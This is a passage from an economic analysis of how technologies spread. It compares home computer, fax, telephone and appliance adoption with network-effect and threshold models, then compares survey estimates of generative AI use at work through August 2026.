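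In the single-user phase, many owners did not use their computers much. In 1993, 35 percent of home users used them one day a week or less. The Roanoke Times remarked of the 1989 results that people used all this computing power mainly for one serious task, word processing. It quoted Tracy Licklider, president of a large Boston computer users' group, who thought people had always "oversold and romanticized what computers can do".

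Email did not displace the older uses. The number of people using a computer at home rose from 81 million in 1997 to 139 million in 2001. The share of them who did word processing fell slightly, but the number rose from about 49 million to 76 million. The number using email rose from about 29 million to 103 million, an increase about 16 million larger than the increase in home users. So even if every newcomer used email, millions of people who already used a home computer must also have started using it.

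### Whether growth sped up

The yearly gain in ownership nearly quadrupled between the late 1980s and 2000, but that alone does not show that the internet made a difference, because gains always rise in the lower half of an S-curve. Proportional growth was steady at 11 to 13 percent a year from 1984 to 1997.

A fairer test is whether ownership grew faster than a single S-curve would predict. If every household would eventually buy a computer, the ceiling in Griliches's logistic formula is 100 percent. A curve through the 1984 and 1993 figures then has a slope, b, of 0.13 and gives 14.8 percent for 1989, close to the recorded 15.0. Extending the curve gives 33 percent for 1997, 42 percent for August 2000, 46 percent for 2001 and 53 percent for 2003. Actual ownership was higher each time, at 37, 51, 56 and 62 percent.

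Growth sped up from a slope of about 0.17 between 1993 and 1997 to 0.20 between 1997 and 2001, then slowed to 0.11. Assuming a lower ceiling would lower the projections and make the speed-up larger. By September 2001, ownership was about 10 percentage points above the earlier trend, or roughly 11 million households. The size of the gap is approximate because the earlier trend is based on only three surveys.

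The timing fits the internet reasonably well. In October 1997 about half of the households with a computer were online, and by September 2001 the share was 90 percent. Over that period the share of all households that had a computer but no internet access fell from 19 percent to 6 percent, so all of the net growth in computer ownership was in connected homes. InternetNews' *Computer, Net Access Standard for Many Americans* quotes the Census analyst Eric Newburger as saying, in effect, that having a computer and being online were becoming the same thing.

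This does not prove that people bought computers in order to get online. Once most new machines came with a modem, a family that bought a computer for schoolwork would probably have connected it to the internet anyway. Demand had also begun to pick up before the first widely used web browser came out in 1993. According to *Access and Use Issues*, American shipments of personal computers rose 3.4 percent from 1990 to 1991 and 23.2 percent from 1991 to 1992. These figures include office machines, but they suggest that something besides the internet was already increasing sales.

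### Cheaper and better machines

The most likely explanation is that the computer itself changed. Tech Monitor reports that 41 percent of home computers had a hard disk in 1989 and 23 percent had a modem. By 1993, 81 percent of people with a home computer had a hard disk in their newest one, and 39 percent had a fax or modem.

Owners were also replacing their machines faster. According to the 1997 successor to Kominski's report on computer use, the share of owners who had obtained their newest machine in the survey year or the year before rose from 29 percent in 1989 to 39 percent in 1993 and 49 percent in 1997. As a share of all households, these recent buyers grew from about 4 percent to 9 and then 18 percent. Ownership grew by only about 6 points over the period the 1997 question covered, so roughly two thirds of the recent buyers in that survey must already have had a computer. Better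 hardware would explain the faster replacement, but so would a wish to get online with a machine fast enough for the web.

Ownership by income gives a partial test of the two explanations. The next table shows Kominski and Newburger's figures, with income brackets in each year's dollars.

| Household income | 1984 | 1989 | 1993 | 1997 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $15,000 to $19,999 | 5% | 8% | 12% | 17% |
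| $25,000 to $34,999 | 12% | 15% | 21% | 32% |
| $50,000 to $74,999 | 22% | 32% | 45% | 61% |
| $75,000 and over | 22% | 44% | 60% | 76% |

In 1984 the richest households were no more likely to own a computer than those one income bracket down, and more than three quarters of the richest had none. Most of them could have afforded a computer, so they presumably saw too little use for one.

Price appears to have mattered more further down the income scale. Between 1993 and 1997, home computer ownership in the $25,000 to $34,999 bracket rose by 2.7 percentage points a year, compared with 0.6 in the late 1980s. In the top bracket it rose by about 4 points a year throughout, and adoption there did not speed up even after allowing for how few households still lacked a computer. Yet the top bracket was the most likely to go online. In 1997, 44 percent of its adults with a home computer used the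 internet at home, compared with about 30 percent in the brackets below $50,000. If the internet had been the main reason for the speed-up before 1997, the speed-up should have appeared in the top bracket first. The pattern fits better with falling prices bringing in middle-income families.

Inflation complicates this comparison, because $75,000 in 1997 bought only about as much as $49,000 had in 1984, so each bracket included poorer households over time. The comparison also stops in 1997, just before the fastest growth and the largest rise in internet access, so the internet may have contributed much more to the later gains than to the earlier ones.

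National ownership figures cannot separate the effect of network value from the effect of falling prices. In the worked example, a price of 0.77 gives a single-user tool 23 percent of the population, which is about the home computer's share in 1993. If network value then raises the product's worth to each person to y(1 + n), adoption rises to 48 percent at the same price. Cutting the price from 0.77 to 0.52 has the same effect without any network value. The home computer got cheaper, better and more connected over the same years, and any mixture of these changes could have produced the same curve.

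How much owners used their computers also points to better machines. Among adults with a computer at home, 53 percent used it in 1984, 58 percent in 1989, 66 percent in 1993 and 71 percent in 1997. Under Cabral's test, average use should fall as less keen buyers join, unless network effects are at work. The rise therefore fits a network effect, but most of it had happened by 1993, when few homes were online. Better software is a more plausible reason, since the share of adult owners who used word processing rose from 33 percent in 1984 to 62 percent in 1989.

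### Friends, neighbors and first purchases

Goolsbee and Klenow (2002), in *Evidence on Learning and Network Externalities in the Diffusion of Home Computers*, avoided part of this problem by comparing households at one time instead of following the whole country over many years. Families across the United States faced similar computer prices and could buy similar models, so differences between places in first-time computer purchases must mostly have other causes.

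Austan Goolsbee and Peter Klenow used data on 110,000 American households in 1997. After controlling for individual characteristics, they found that people were more likely to buy their first computer if they lived in an area where ownership was already widespread, or if a large share of their friends and relatives owned one.

Neither pattern is enough to show influence. A university town will have many computer owners and many likely buyers even if nobody there affects anyone else's decision, and statistical controls account only for the traits that a survey records. The measure of friends and family can differ between two households on the same street, so a good local computer store can't explain that pattern. But friends tend to have similar jobs and interests, which could explain it. Goolsbee and Klenow ran further tests and concluded that neither unobserved common traits nor features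 of the area were likely to account for the results.

They then asked which owners had this influence. It seemed to come from experienced and intensive users, and it had no link to any particular type of software, but it did seem to depend on the use of email and the internet. If neighbors mattered mainly because they lent out programs or explained how to use a word processor, the effect should have varied with the software they used. A link to email looks more like a direct network effect, since every friend with email is one more person to write to.

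Learning remains a rival explanation, as it was for colleagues and spreadsheets, because a neighbor who goes online every day is also well placed to show a beginner how. The study also covers only one year, when 18 percent of households were online, so it can't be used to test whether neighbors had less influence in the 1980s, as a before-and-after comparison would require. An effect between neighbors also doesn't translate directly into a share of national growth.

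Still, the result helps explain why the home computer avoided the slow start of most networked technologies. Its first buyers found it worth the price for writing and games, so by 1993 nearly a quarter of households had a machine that could join a network once a modem was added. Universities and employers had already taken the network past critical mass, so the people home users wanted to reach were often online. About 30 million Americans used email at work in 1997.

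### A second wave of adoption

A product has a second wave of adoption when a new use attracts people whom the earlier version did not. The home computer fits this description, with ownership about 10 percentage points above its earlier trend by 2001. Lower prices and better machines probably explain some of that gap, especially in its early years.

The home computer is a weaker example of a product breaking through a ceiling, because ownership had not levelled off before the internet arrived. It was still rising in 1993, slightly faster than before. A forecaster in 1991 would have had to guess the ceiling from how people used their computers. If word processing was the only serious use, households that wrote little had no reason to buy one, and a ceiling well below half of households would have seemed sensible. That guess could have been right for the computer of 1991 and still far too low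 for the share of homes that had one ten years later.

The slowdown after 2001 made the same mistake easy to make. In 2003, 45 percent of households had no internet access at home. Of these, 39 percent said the main reason was that they did not need it or were not interested, while 23 percent cited the cost and 23 percent the lack of an adequate computer. More than 60 percent of the uninterested householders were 55 or older. Lack of interest among older people looks like a firm limit, since lower prices would not remove it. But the U.S. Census Bureau's *Households With a Computer and Internet Use* (2010) shows home internet use at 61.7 percent of households in 2007 and 68.7 percent in 2009, a higher share than had owned a computer at all in 2003. The wording of the questions changed between surveys, and the Bureau stopped asking about computer ownership in 2007, so the two series can't be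 joined exactly.

An adoption ceiling estimated during a product's single-user phase therefore applies only to that version of the product. The ceiling is more likely to rise if the product can take on new uses. A basic calculator could only become cheaper and smaller, and it reached new people by becoming a feature of the phone. A home computer could run programs written after its owner bought it, and a modem let its owner communicate with other people. Anyone who compares generative AI with the personal computer is in effect comparing it with two products, one before the internet and one after, which grew at different rates.

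## What studies of many products show

The calculator, the spreadsheet, the fax machine, email and the home computer all became cheaper or better while they spread, so none of their histories isolates the effect of the network. Comparing many products might isolate it, because prices fall in most markets for new electronics but only some of those markets have network effects. Marketing researchers have made most of these comparisons, and they have looked mainly at how fast products spread.

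### A slow start and then a surge

Goldenberg, Libai and Muller (2010), in *The chilling effects of network externalities*, argued that network effects slow early sales because potential customers wait until enough others have bought the product to make it useful. This challenged the usual view that network effects make a market grow faster.

Goldenberg and colleagues tested the idea with an agent-based model, a computer simulation in which each consumer individually follows a simple rule. In the standard version, a consumer may buy because of advertising or contact with an owner, much as in Bass's formula. They added a threshold, so that even a consumer who has heard about the product and likes it waits until a certain share of the market has adopted it. This separates two influences that Bass's q combines, news passed between neighbors and the total number of adopters.

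The simulated market starts slowly and then surges. The surge does not make up for the delay, because a firm values a sale in ten years less than one today. Goldenberg and colleagues call the loss in present value (the worth today of all future profits) "substantial". The loss is larger when consumers have similar thresholds, and it occurs even if no rival standard gives buyers another reason to wait.

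They also adapted the Bass model to sales of fax machines, CB radios (two-way radios popular with drivers), CD players, DVD players and cellular telephone service. All five showed what they call a "hockey stick" pattern, a long flat stretch followed by a steep rise.

This pattern is weak evidence on its own, because single-user tools also start slowly. Peres and colleagues summarize a study by Peter Golder and Gerard Tellis of 31 successful products in the United States. Those launched after the Second World War took six years on average to take off. By then, 1.7 percent of the eventual market had bought one and the price had fallen to 63 percent of its original level. The fax machine took about the average time, while the pocket calculator and the spreadsheet were quicker. All five products that Goldenberg and colleagues fitted have some kind of network effect, so they cannot show what a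 slow start looks like without one.

Cellular service is also a doubtful example. *Network externalities and other perspectives of research*, a chapter from the University of Padua, points out that mobile phones spread quite quickly because their first owners could call everyone who already had a telephone. A slow start may therefore be due more to price or patchy coverage than to a shortage of people to call.

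### How much depends on the threshold

An example in the Padua chapter shows how much the threshold assumption matters. It uses a Bass curve with p = 0.003 and q = 0.5, and thresholds that follow a bell curve with an average of 20 percent and a standard deviation of 20 percentage points. The average person waits until a fifth of the market has adopted, but about 16 percent don't need anyone else to adopt first.

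In the chapter's formula, the number of adopters at any time is the Bass curve multiplied by the share of people whose thresholds that curve has passed. News of the product therefore spreads at its usual pace, as if the people who are still waiting had already bought it. If only actual owners spread the news, the formula becomes

new adopters in a period = (p + q × N) × (F(N) − N)

where N is the share of the market that has adopted and F(N) is the share of people whose threshold is N or lower. The next table shows how many years adoption takes to reach three levels, using the same numbers throughout.

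| Assumption | 10% adopt | 50% adopt | 90% adopt |
|---|---|---|---|
| No thresholds | 5.9 years | 10.2 years | 14.6 years |
| Thresholds, but news spreads at its usual pace | 7.5 years | 10.4 years | 14.6 years |
| Thresholds, and only owners spread the news | 34 years | 44 years | 49 years |

A modeling choice that may seem minor has a large effect on the firm's loss. If every sale earns the same profit and the firm discounts future profits at 10 percent a year, the thresholds reduce the product's present value by about 7 percent in the second row and more than 90 percent in the third.

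The result is nearly automatic because F(N) in the last formula can't be greater than 1, so for a given p and q, thresholds can only reduce the number of new adopters at each level of N. In the third row, the climb from 10 to 90 percent takes about 15 years, versus 9 years without thresholds, so the surge is fast only compared with the three decades before it. A threshold means that a product must have enough other users before someone will buy it. It leaves out the possibility that a large network makes people keener to buy than they would be if the product had no network, as in the y(1 + n) case of the worked example.

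Hubert Gatignon and Roland Rust raised a similar objection in replies the journal printed with the study. In *Preface to "The chilling effects of network externalities"*, the editors, Stremersch, Lehmann and Dekimpe (2010), agree that the threshold "loads the dice in favor of finding chilling effects". They add that any simulation is only as realistic as the individual behavior it assumes.

Mukherjee (2014), in *How chilling are network externalities?*, defended the model against the charge that it assumes its own conclusion. Mukherjee ran the original simulations' rules on actual social networks instead of a regular grid. The slowdown was milder in larger networks and in those where people had more contacts, and worse in networks with more clustering, where a person's contacts tend to know one another. Adoption slowed most of the time but not always, and Mukherjee concludes that the slowdown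 is not built into the model. The formula above allows no exceptions, so the exceptions presumably come from something it leaves out, such as chance differences in who hears about the product early. They show that a slowdown is not strictly guaranteed, but a model that nearly always produces one is still a poor test of whether it occurs.

The finding on clustering seems to conflict with Rohlfs's advice to build a service one group at a time. Muller and Peres, in *Innovation Diffusion*, cite Mukherjee's study for the view that clustering might help a networked product reach critical mass. The disagreement probably comes from different assumptions about whose adoption matters to a buyer. If people care how many users there are in total, tight groups hinder adoption because news keeps circulating among people who have already heard it. If they care only whether their own friends have joined,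 a tight group can reach the level of adoption it needs even if the rest of the country ignores the product. The simulations by Goldenberg and colleagues assume the first case. Rohlfs had the second in mind, which seems more realistic for fax machines and email.

Data on real people's thresholds would help settle the argument, but Muller and Peres note that researchers have surprisingly little. One exception, *Local cascades induced global contagion*, studied how Skype, the internet calling service, spread around the world. It found that thresholds varied from person to person, that a steady flow of people joined without waiting for others, and that some people would not join at all. Skype spread slowly compared with the sudden cascades that threshold models usually predict. These findings support the idea that some users wait for others, but, as with spreadsheet buyers and their colleagues,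 they may have been waiting for news of the product rather than for a larger network.

Guseo and Guidolin (2009), in *Cellular Automata with Network Incubation in Information Technology Diffusion*, fitted a different threshold model to American fax machine sales. They let the average threshold fall over time and looked for a date that separates a long incubation period from the takeoff. They defined the critical mass as the number of machines sold by that date. The model describes the fax record well, but it can't show that a shortage of other users caused the delay. If a product sold slowly until its parts became cheaper, it would also have a takeoff date, and therefore a critical mass under this definition.

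### Evidence that network effects can speed growth

Tellis (2010), who also co-wrote the study of 31 products, argues in *Network effects: Do they warm or chill a budding product?* that network effects generally make markets more efficient and that Goldenberg and colleagues left out other variables. If a price cut or an improved product arrives in the same year as a surge in sales, a statistical model without those variables will attribute the surge to network effects.

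Tellis cites Microsoft Word, whose early users may have made the program more useful to others and so prompted them to buy it. In earlier research with two colleagues, he found that network effects can speed up the replacement of a product by a better one. That research concerns switches between rival products, such as from VisiCalc to 1-2-3 and then to Excel. A market can move quickly to a better word processor even if the first word processors took years to catch on, so Tellis's evidence is consistent with the slow start.

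Competing standards are another reason to wait, because a buyer may end up with a machine that nobody supports. Christophe Van den Bulte and Stefan Stremersch compared many fitted Bass curves in 2004 and found that markets with competing standards had a higher ratio of q to p. A high ratio can come from a low p, which lengthens the slow start, or a high q, which steepens later growth. With q at 0.5, for example, cutting p from 0.03 to 0.003 delays peak sales from the fifth year to the tenth. Their result fits the pattern Goldenberg and colleagues describe, and it comes from real markets instead of a simulation.

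Even so, factors other than networks also affect the ratio of q to p. Van den Bulte and Stremersch also found that it was higher in countries with greater income inequality, so a high ratio may partly reflect how long poorer households had to wait until they could afford the product. Peres and colleagues conclude that there is still no consensus on whether network effects speed up growth overall.

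### Players, sets and things to play

Stremersch, Tellis and colleagues (2007), in *Indirect Network Effects in New Product Growth*, studied markets where the network effect works through complements. Using yearly data on nine products, from black-and-white television to DVD players, they compared sales of each device (the "hardware") with the number of things to watch, play or visit on it (the "software").

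In theory, these markets can get stuck because consumers wait for software and software firms wait for consumers. If this were common, software should usually take off first. The study defines takeoff as the year when sales growth speeds up most relative to existing sales, and applies the same rule to software.

| Which took off first | Products |
|---|---|
| Hardware | Black-and-white television, CD players, i-mode (a Japanese mobile internet service), the World Wide Web, Laserdisc |
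| Both in the same year | Color television, DVD players, the Game Boy |
| Software | CD-ROM |

Sales of some devices took off when there was still little to use them for. Television sets took off in 1947, when the United States had seven stations on the air. Color sets took off when broadcasters were showing 560 hours of color programs a year, about an hour and a half a day for the whole country.

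The takeoff dates are uncertain. Stremersch and colleagues date the takeoff of color television six years earlier than Golder and Tellis did, so a gap of a year or so between hardware and software means little. They therefore also tested whether past figures for hardware or software helped predict the other, after accounting for the other's own past figures. The number of devices already sold helped predict the supply of software in five markets, but the supply of software helped predict device sales in the expected direction only for CD players.

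The histories of these products suggest why, since each had enough value on its own, or with a single complement, to attract its first buyers. General Electric and RCA made television sets and owned many of the early stations, so they could pay for broadcasts out of sales of sets. Nintendo often sold the Game Boy with the puzzle game Tetris, which gave people a reason to buy it regardless of how many other games were available. VisiCalc played a similar role for some buyers of the Apple II. The first web users already had email and more pages than anyone could read.

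This suggests that indirect network effects seldom delay the adoption of a product that is already useful with a few complements. The evidence from the nine markets is limited because each series covers only a few years and counts titles without measuring their quality. Stremersch and colleagues also acknowledge that they studied only technologies that survived.

### How far products spread in American homes

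Studies of many products provide much less evidence about ceilings. Household surveys allow a rough comparison, but only for a few familiar goods. In the next table, the 1978 and 2001 appliance figures come from the Energy Information Administration's household surveys, and the 1940 refrigerator figure and the telephone figures come from the U.S. Census Bureau.

| Product | Type | Earlier share of households | Share around 2001 |
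|---|---|---|---|
| Refrigerator | Single-user | 44% (1940) | Nearly 100% |
| Microwave oven | Single-user | 8% (1978) | 86% |
| Dishwasher | Single-user | 35% (1978) | 53% |
| Telephone | Networked | 42% (1929), 31% (1933) | 98% (2000) |
| Separate fax machine | Networked | No comparable figure | About 10% |

The table gives little support to the claim that networked technologies reach a higher ceiling than single-user tools. The refrigerator, a single-user tool, is the most common product in the table, and the fax machine, a networked one, is the least common. The telephone and the dishwasher fit the claim, but the differences within each type are much larger than any difference between the types. The calculator, another single-user tool, is not in the table but would be near the top.

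The ceiling on a product's adoption depends on what it replaces and what it requires, as the microwave oven and the dishwasher show. Both save time in the kitchen, and neither becomes more useful when the neighbors own one. A microwave fits on a counter and plugs into any socket. A dishwasher usually needs plumbing and floor space, often needs a landlord's consent, and does a job that the household can already do in its sink. Microwaves became more common in homes than dishwashers during the 1980s, although dishwashers had been on sale for much longer.

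The share of American households with a telephone fell by about a quarter between 1929 and 1933, and did not pass its 1929 level until the early 1940s. Over the 1930s, the share with a refrigerator rose from about 8 percent to 44 percent. When the Depression cut incomes, a family could end its monthly telephone bill by giving up the service, but a refrigerator it had already paid for cost little to keep and would have raised little money if sold. Part of the difference is therefore that the telephone was a subscription rather than a purchase, and a family could drop a single-user subscription for the same reason.

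The network effect should have made the telephone's decline worse, since each family that left gave the others one fewer household to call. But unlike the network good in the worked example, the telephone kept some of its users, and ownership stopped falling at 31 percent of households. Most families probably cared about reaching only a few relatives, a doctor and some shops, and the first to give up their telephones were likely the poorest or the least attached to them. Businesses also kept their lines, so the remaining households could still reach most of the places they needed. Telephones later spread to nearly every household, but over decades when higher incomes and new lines would have raised ownership even without a network effect.

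### Price, time and what people already have

Falling prices are the most obvious alternative explanation to network effects, and they affect how fast and how far products spread. Prices fell before takeoff in the 31 products, which fits this explanation but doesn't prove it, because a firm may also cut prices once it expects sales to grow. Stremersch and colleagues found that price had little effect on sales in most of their nine markets. They suggest that price was seldom prohibitive, since the average device cost $570 at launch. Price probably matters more for expensive products like the first fax machines or home computers.

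Economists also disagree about what makes prices fall. Stan Liebowitz and Stephen Margolis argue that the cost of new technologies falls steadily mainly because of technical progress, and less because of the scale of production. If so, most of the fall would have happened regardless of how many people bought the product, and falling costs are a separate cause of growth from network effects. The calculator is a partial exception, because its own sales paid for much of the improvement in chips. Technical progress and network effects can also reinforce each other, as in the model by Economides and Himmelberg, so there may be no clear way to divide the growth between them.

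Adoption speed also depends on whether a product fills its owner's time or saves it. According to Peres and colleagues, entertainment electronics such as televisions and CD players take off faster than kitchen and laundry appliances. Visitors can see a television working, while someone buying a washing machine has to judge whether the hours saved are worth the price. Most of the fast-growing entertainment products also depend on broadcasts, discs or games. A study that compared them with appliances would find that products with indirect network effects spread faster, but the reason might be that people enjoy them more.

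Van den Bulte also found that products launched later spread faster. Across 31 household and electronic products in the United States, the speed of spread rose by about 2 percent for each later year of launch between 1946 and 1980, nearly doubling over the whole period. Comparing an old product directly with a new one therefore favors the new one. This counts slightly against the idea that fax machines took off at an ordinary pace, because Group 3 machines arrived nine years after the pocket calculator and should have spread faster.

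Finally, some products can use infrastructure that other people have already paid for. Mobile phones and fax machines connected to the existing telephone network, although a fax machine still needed another one at the far end. Email reached office workers through computers that their employers had bought for word processing and accounts. Refrigerators could not spread in much of the countryside until power lines arrived. A networked product that runs on widely owned equipment can therefore start quickly, and a single-user tool that needs new wiring or plumbing can start slowly, the reverse of what the speed claim predicts.

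None of the studies accounts for all of these influences at once, and none compares a balanced group of single-user and networked products. The evidence that networked products often start slowly is fairly good, because it comes from theory, the fax record and fitted curves. It is much less certain how long the delay lasts and whether the two kinds of product generally reach different adoption ceilings.

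### The Picturephone and other missing curves

The American telephone company AT&T showed the Picturephone, a telephone with a screen, at the 1964 New York World's Fair. It began commercial service in Pittsburgh in 1970 at $160 a month, and executives expected a million sets to be in use by 1980. The number in use never reached 500, and the company gave up on the service during the 1970s. The service was already failing when Rohlfs published his analysis in 1974.

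With so few sets, a subscriber had almost nobody to call, so the Picturephone looks like a network that never reached critical mass. The threshold formula shows how a product can get stuck. Suppose the average threshold is still 20 percent but people are more alike, with a standard deviation of 8 percentage points instead of 20. Fewer than 1 percent of people will adopt without waiting for others, and adoption stops at about 0.8 percent. If something pushed adoption to 10 percent, it would then spread to nearly everyone without further help. Goldenberg and colleagues found that the slowdown is worse when thresholds are similar, and this is an extreme case.

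The sales record can't show that this happened, however. Sales will be near zero both for a product that people would gladly use if their friends had it and for one that nobody wants. The Picturephone was expensive, ordinary telephones already carried most of what people had to say, and many people may have preferred not to appear on a screen. Huang and Wang (2026), in *Using a mixed opinion dynamics and innovation diffusion model*, study the related question of why some products get good reviews but sell poorly. They point out that most threshold models consider how many of a person's friends have adopted a product but ignore what people think of it. Without evidence about opinions, it is hard to tell a failure to coordinate from a lack of demand.

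Failed products like the Picturephone rarely appear in studies of adoption, since they leave no S-curve to fit. Golder and Tellis chose successful products, and all nine markets studied by Stremersch and colleagues survived. This survivorship bias especially affects networked products, which tend to disappear if they fall short of critical mass, while a single-user tool with limited appeal can keep a small group of buyers for decades, as the dishwasher did, and still leave a record.

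Leaving out failed products can reverse a comparison of adoption ceilings. Suppose that ten single-user tools each reach half of all households, while of ten networked products, four reach 90 percent and six fall to zero. A study of the survivors would find an average of 90 percent for networked products and 50 percent for single-user tools. With the failures included, the average for networked products is 36 percent. Both averages are correct, but the higher one is relevant to a networked product that has already passed its critical mass, and the lower one to a networked product that has just gone on sale.

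The bias probably also leads the studies to understate the time to takeoff for networked products, because products that never take off are left out of the average.

Video calling eventually spread through services such as Skype, which ran on computers that people had already bought for other purposes and offered free calls between users. AT&T had put video calling on sale more than 30 years earlier, so someone who studied only Skype would wrongly conclude that the technology took off within a few years of its launch.

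## Generative AI adoption so far

Generative AI had much the same advantage at its launch as Skype. When the American company OpenAI released the chatbot ChatGPT in November 2022, people could try it free on a computer or phone they already owned. It was useful even to its first user, so nobody had to wait for a network to form. Judging by the earlier cases, it should have spread quickly, and it did. How quickly it spread, and whether it is still spreading, are less clear because surveys disagree widely and one of the best known recorded a fall in adoption in August 2026.

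### Asking about AI as the government asked about computers

For that survey, described in *The Rapid Adoption of Generative AI*, Bick, Blandin and Deming (2024) wanted a figure they could compare with earlier ones for computers. They added questions to the Real-Time Population Survey, an online survey of Americans aged 18 to 64 that copies the timing and much of the wording of the government's Current Population Survey. In 1984, government interviewers asked workers whether they directly used a computer for their job. The new question, as given in FRED's *Generative Artificial Intelligence, Adoption Rate for Work*, is "Do you use Generative AI for your job?" A second question asks about use outside the job. People who answer yes are counted as users no matter how rarely they use it.

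Each quarter, the survey company Qualtrics recruits about 5,000 respondents from a panel of some 15 million volunteers and pays them a few dollars each. The panel is not a random sample, so Qualtrics sets quotas for characteristics such as age, education and income, and drops people who rush. The researchers weight the answers to match the government survey. People who answer online surveys for money may still be more interested in new software than others of the same age and income, and weights can't correct for that. Comparisons with other data are fairly reassuring. The survey reproduces government figures for job tenure and industry, which weren't used to choose the sample. Its estimates of ChatGPT use are also close to those of a survey that recruits people by postal address and includes those without internet access.

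The measure of hours is rougher. Users report how many days they used AI for work and pick a range for the time spent per day, such as 15 minutes to an hour or one to four hours. These ranges give a lower and an upper limit for the share of all working hours, and the published figure is the midpoint, according to FRED's *Generative Artificial Intelligence, Work Hours Assisted*. In the first version of the study, the limits for late 2024 were 1 and 5 percent.

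### Faster than the personal computer?

That version found that 27 percent of workers used generative AI for their job in 2024, two years after ChatGPT appeared. In 1984, three years after IBM launched its PC, 25 percent used a computer at work. Bick and colleagues concluded that AI had spread about as fast as the PC at work, and faster than both the PC and the internet once they counted use at home.

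The journal version of *The Rapid Adoption of Generative AI* (2026) raises the estimate of overall use in late 2024 from 39 to 45 percent and concludes that AI spread faster than the PC at work as well as overall. The original estimate of work use was 27 percent, based on surveys from August and November 2024. FRED now gives 33.3 percent for August and 31.0 percent for November. A revision of a few percentage points was therefore enough to change the earlier finding that AI and the PC spread about equally fast at work.

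Both versions count from the release of each technology's first mass-market product, using the IBM PC for computers and ChatGPT for AI. Other dates are defensible. Ready-assembled personal computers had been on sale since 1977, and OpenAI first let outside developers build products on its GPT-3 language model in 2020. The next table shows the results for each starting date. The last column gives the time each technology took to reach 40.5 percent of workers, which is the latest figure for AI. AI first passed that level in November 2025. The computer figures assume that use grew steadily between the government surveys of 1989 and 1993.

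| Starting point | First survey to ask | Time to reach 40.5% of workers |
|---|---|---|
| First ready-assembled computers, 1977 | 25% after 7 years | About 14 years |
| IBM PC, 1981 | 25% after 3 years | About 10 years |
| GPT-3 for developers, 2020 | 33% after 4 years | About 5.5 years |
| ChatGPT, 2022 | 33% after less than 2 years | About 3 years |

At the first survey, the comparison least favorable to AI doesn't settle which technology spread faster, because AI had reached 33 percent after four years and the PC 25 percent after three. AI reached 40.5 percent sooner than the PC whichever starting dates are used, but estimates of its speed range from less than twice to nearly five times that of the PC. The website of Harvard University's *GenAI Adoption Tracker*, which publishes the survey results, gives a figure of three times. The 1984 question also counted people who used terminals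 connected to a large shared computer, some of whom had started before 1981. Counting from the launch of the IBM PC therefore makes PC adoption look faster than it was.

The internet is harder to date, since the ARPANET was running more than 20 years before the first widely used web browser. Counting from that browser's release in 1993, the internet took eight years to reach more than 50 percent of American households. *The State of Generative AI Adoption in 2025* (Bick, Blandin and Deming, 2025) reports that 54.6 percent of working-age adults used generative AI less than three years after ChatGPT's release. The comparison is loose, because the internet figure counts households and the AI figure counts people.

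Much of AI's lead over the PC and the internet comes from being able to build on them. Bick and colleagues point out that a computer user in 1984 needed expensive hardware and an early internet user needed a modem and a subscription, while a chatbot is free or cheap and takes no technical skill. Workers had to get a computer before they could use a spreadsheet, but they already had devices that could run ChatGPT when it was released.

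This also means that answering yes in 2024 reflected a smaller commitment than answering yes in 1984. An office that put a computer on somebody's desk had spent thousands of dollars and probably expected that person to use it most days. A worker who asks a chatbot to reword one email also counts as an adopter. The comparison is sound for counting how many people have tried each technology at work, but it exaggerates how far AI had entered their work by the same date. In 2024, only about a third of those who used generative AI for work had used it every workday of the previous week. On the days they used it, two thirds spent less than an hour on it.

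Younger, more educated and better-paid workers were more likely to be early users of both AI and computers. Men were more likely than women to be early users of AI, but women were ahead with computers in the 1980s, when secretaries were among the first to get them.

### The curve to August 2026

Surveys by the polling company Gallup provide a check on the economists' series. Each one covers more than 20,000 randomly selected employees and asks about AI of any kind. The table compares the two series. The latest Gallup figures are from its *Artificial Intelligence*, and most of the earlier ones are from articles by Andy Kemp, including *AI Use at Work Rises*, *Rising AI Adoption Spurs Workforce Changes* and *Organizational AI Adoption Jumps Six Points*.

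| Quarter | Generative AI for work, any use (FRED; Harvard) | Any AI at work, a few times a year or more (Gallup) | A few times a week or more (Gallup) | Daily (Gallup) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Q3 2024 | 33.3% | | | |
| Q4 2024 | 31.0% | | | |
| Q1 2025 | 32.7% | | | |
| Q2 2025 | 35.1% | 40% | 19% | 8% |
| Q3 2025 | 37.4% | 45% | 23% | 10% |
| Q4 2025 | 40.7% | 46% | 26% | 12% |
| Q1 2026 | 43.4% | 50% | 28% | 13% |
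| Q2 2026 | 45.2% | 52% | 30% | 15% |
| Q3 2026 | 40.5% | 53% | 32% | 16% |

Both series rose until May 2026. Then the economists' figure fell by 4.7 points in one quarter, and the share of working hours in which people used AI fell from 6.3 to 5.3 percent. Harvard University publishes the new figures without explaining the drop.

Chance alone is unlikely to explain the drop. Each survey includes roughly 3,500 employed people, so sampling error would seldom move the figure by more than two or three points. Summer holidays don't explain it either, because the figure rose in August 2025. The volunteers in the quarter of the drop may have been unusual in some way that the weights missed. If so, they differed mostly in their use at work, since use for any purpose slipped only from about 62 percent in May to 60.8 percent.

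Gallup, using a much larger random sample, found a small rise in the same month. But Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *How fast are individuals and firms adopting AI and related technologies?*, a regularly updated collection of adoption figures, notes that a survey by Jonathan Hartley and colleagues also shows work use falling. Work use was probably growing slowly or not at all in the summer of 2026, and a true drop of nearly five points seems unlikely. The earlier dip, in late 2024, reversed within six months. The researchers have also revised their 2024 figures by about as much as the latest drop, and may revise the latest figure too.

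### Why the surveys disagree

Other estimates of AI use at work range from under a quarter to more than three quarters of workers. Pew Research Center (2026) asked American workers about chatbots, and CBS News' *How much time does AI save at work?* reports Census Bureau data on workers. Hürriyet Daily News' *Eurozone workers see AI gains but fear job losses* reports results from a European Central Bank survey of employed people in the euro area.

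Two other surveys cover American firms. The Census Bureau has asked about AI in its Business Trends and Outlook Survey since 2023, and the software vendor Worklytics reports a recent result from it. The Federal Reserve Bank of Atlanta asked senior executives about AI in November 2025, in its Survey of Business Uncertainty. Allen (2026) compares both with the economists' survey in *Monitoring AI Adoption in the US Economy*, a Federal Reserve note.

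| Survey | Who answered | What counted as use | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pew, February 2026 | Employed US adults | Chatbots for tasks at work | 38% |
| Harvard, August 2026 | Employed Americans aged 18 to 64 | Generative AI for the job, however seldom | 40.5% |
| European Central Bank, August 2026 | Employed people in the euro area | AI at work at least weekly | 44% |
| Gallup, August 2026 | US employees | Any AI at work, a few times a year or more | 53% |
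| Census Bureau, reported August 2026 | US workers | AI on the job | About 55% |
| Census Bureau, September 2026 | US firms | AI in any business function in the past two weeks | 23.8% |
| Atlanta Fed, November 2025 | US executives, weighted by number of employees | AI use by the firm | 78% |

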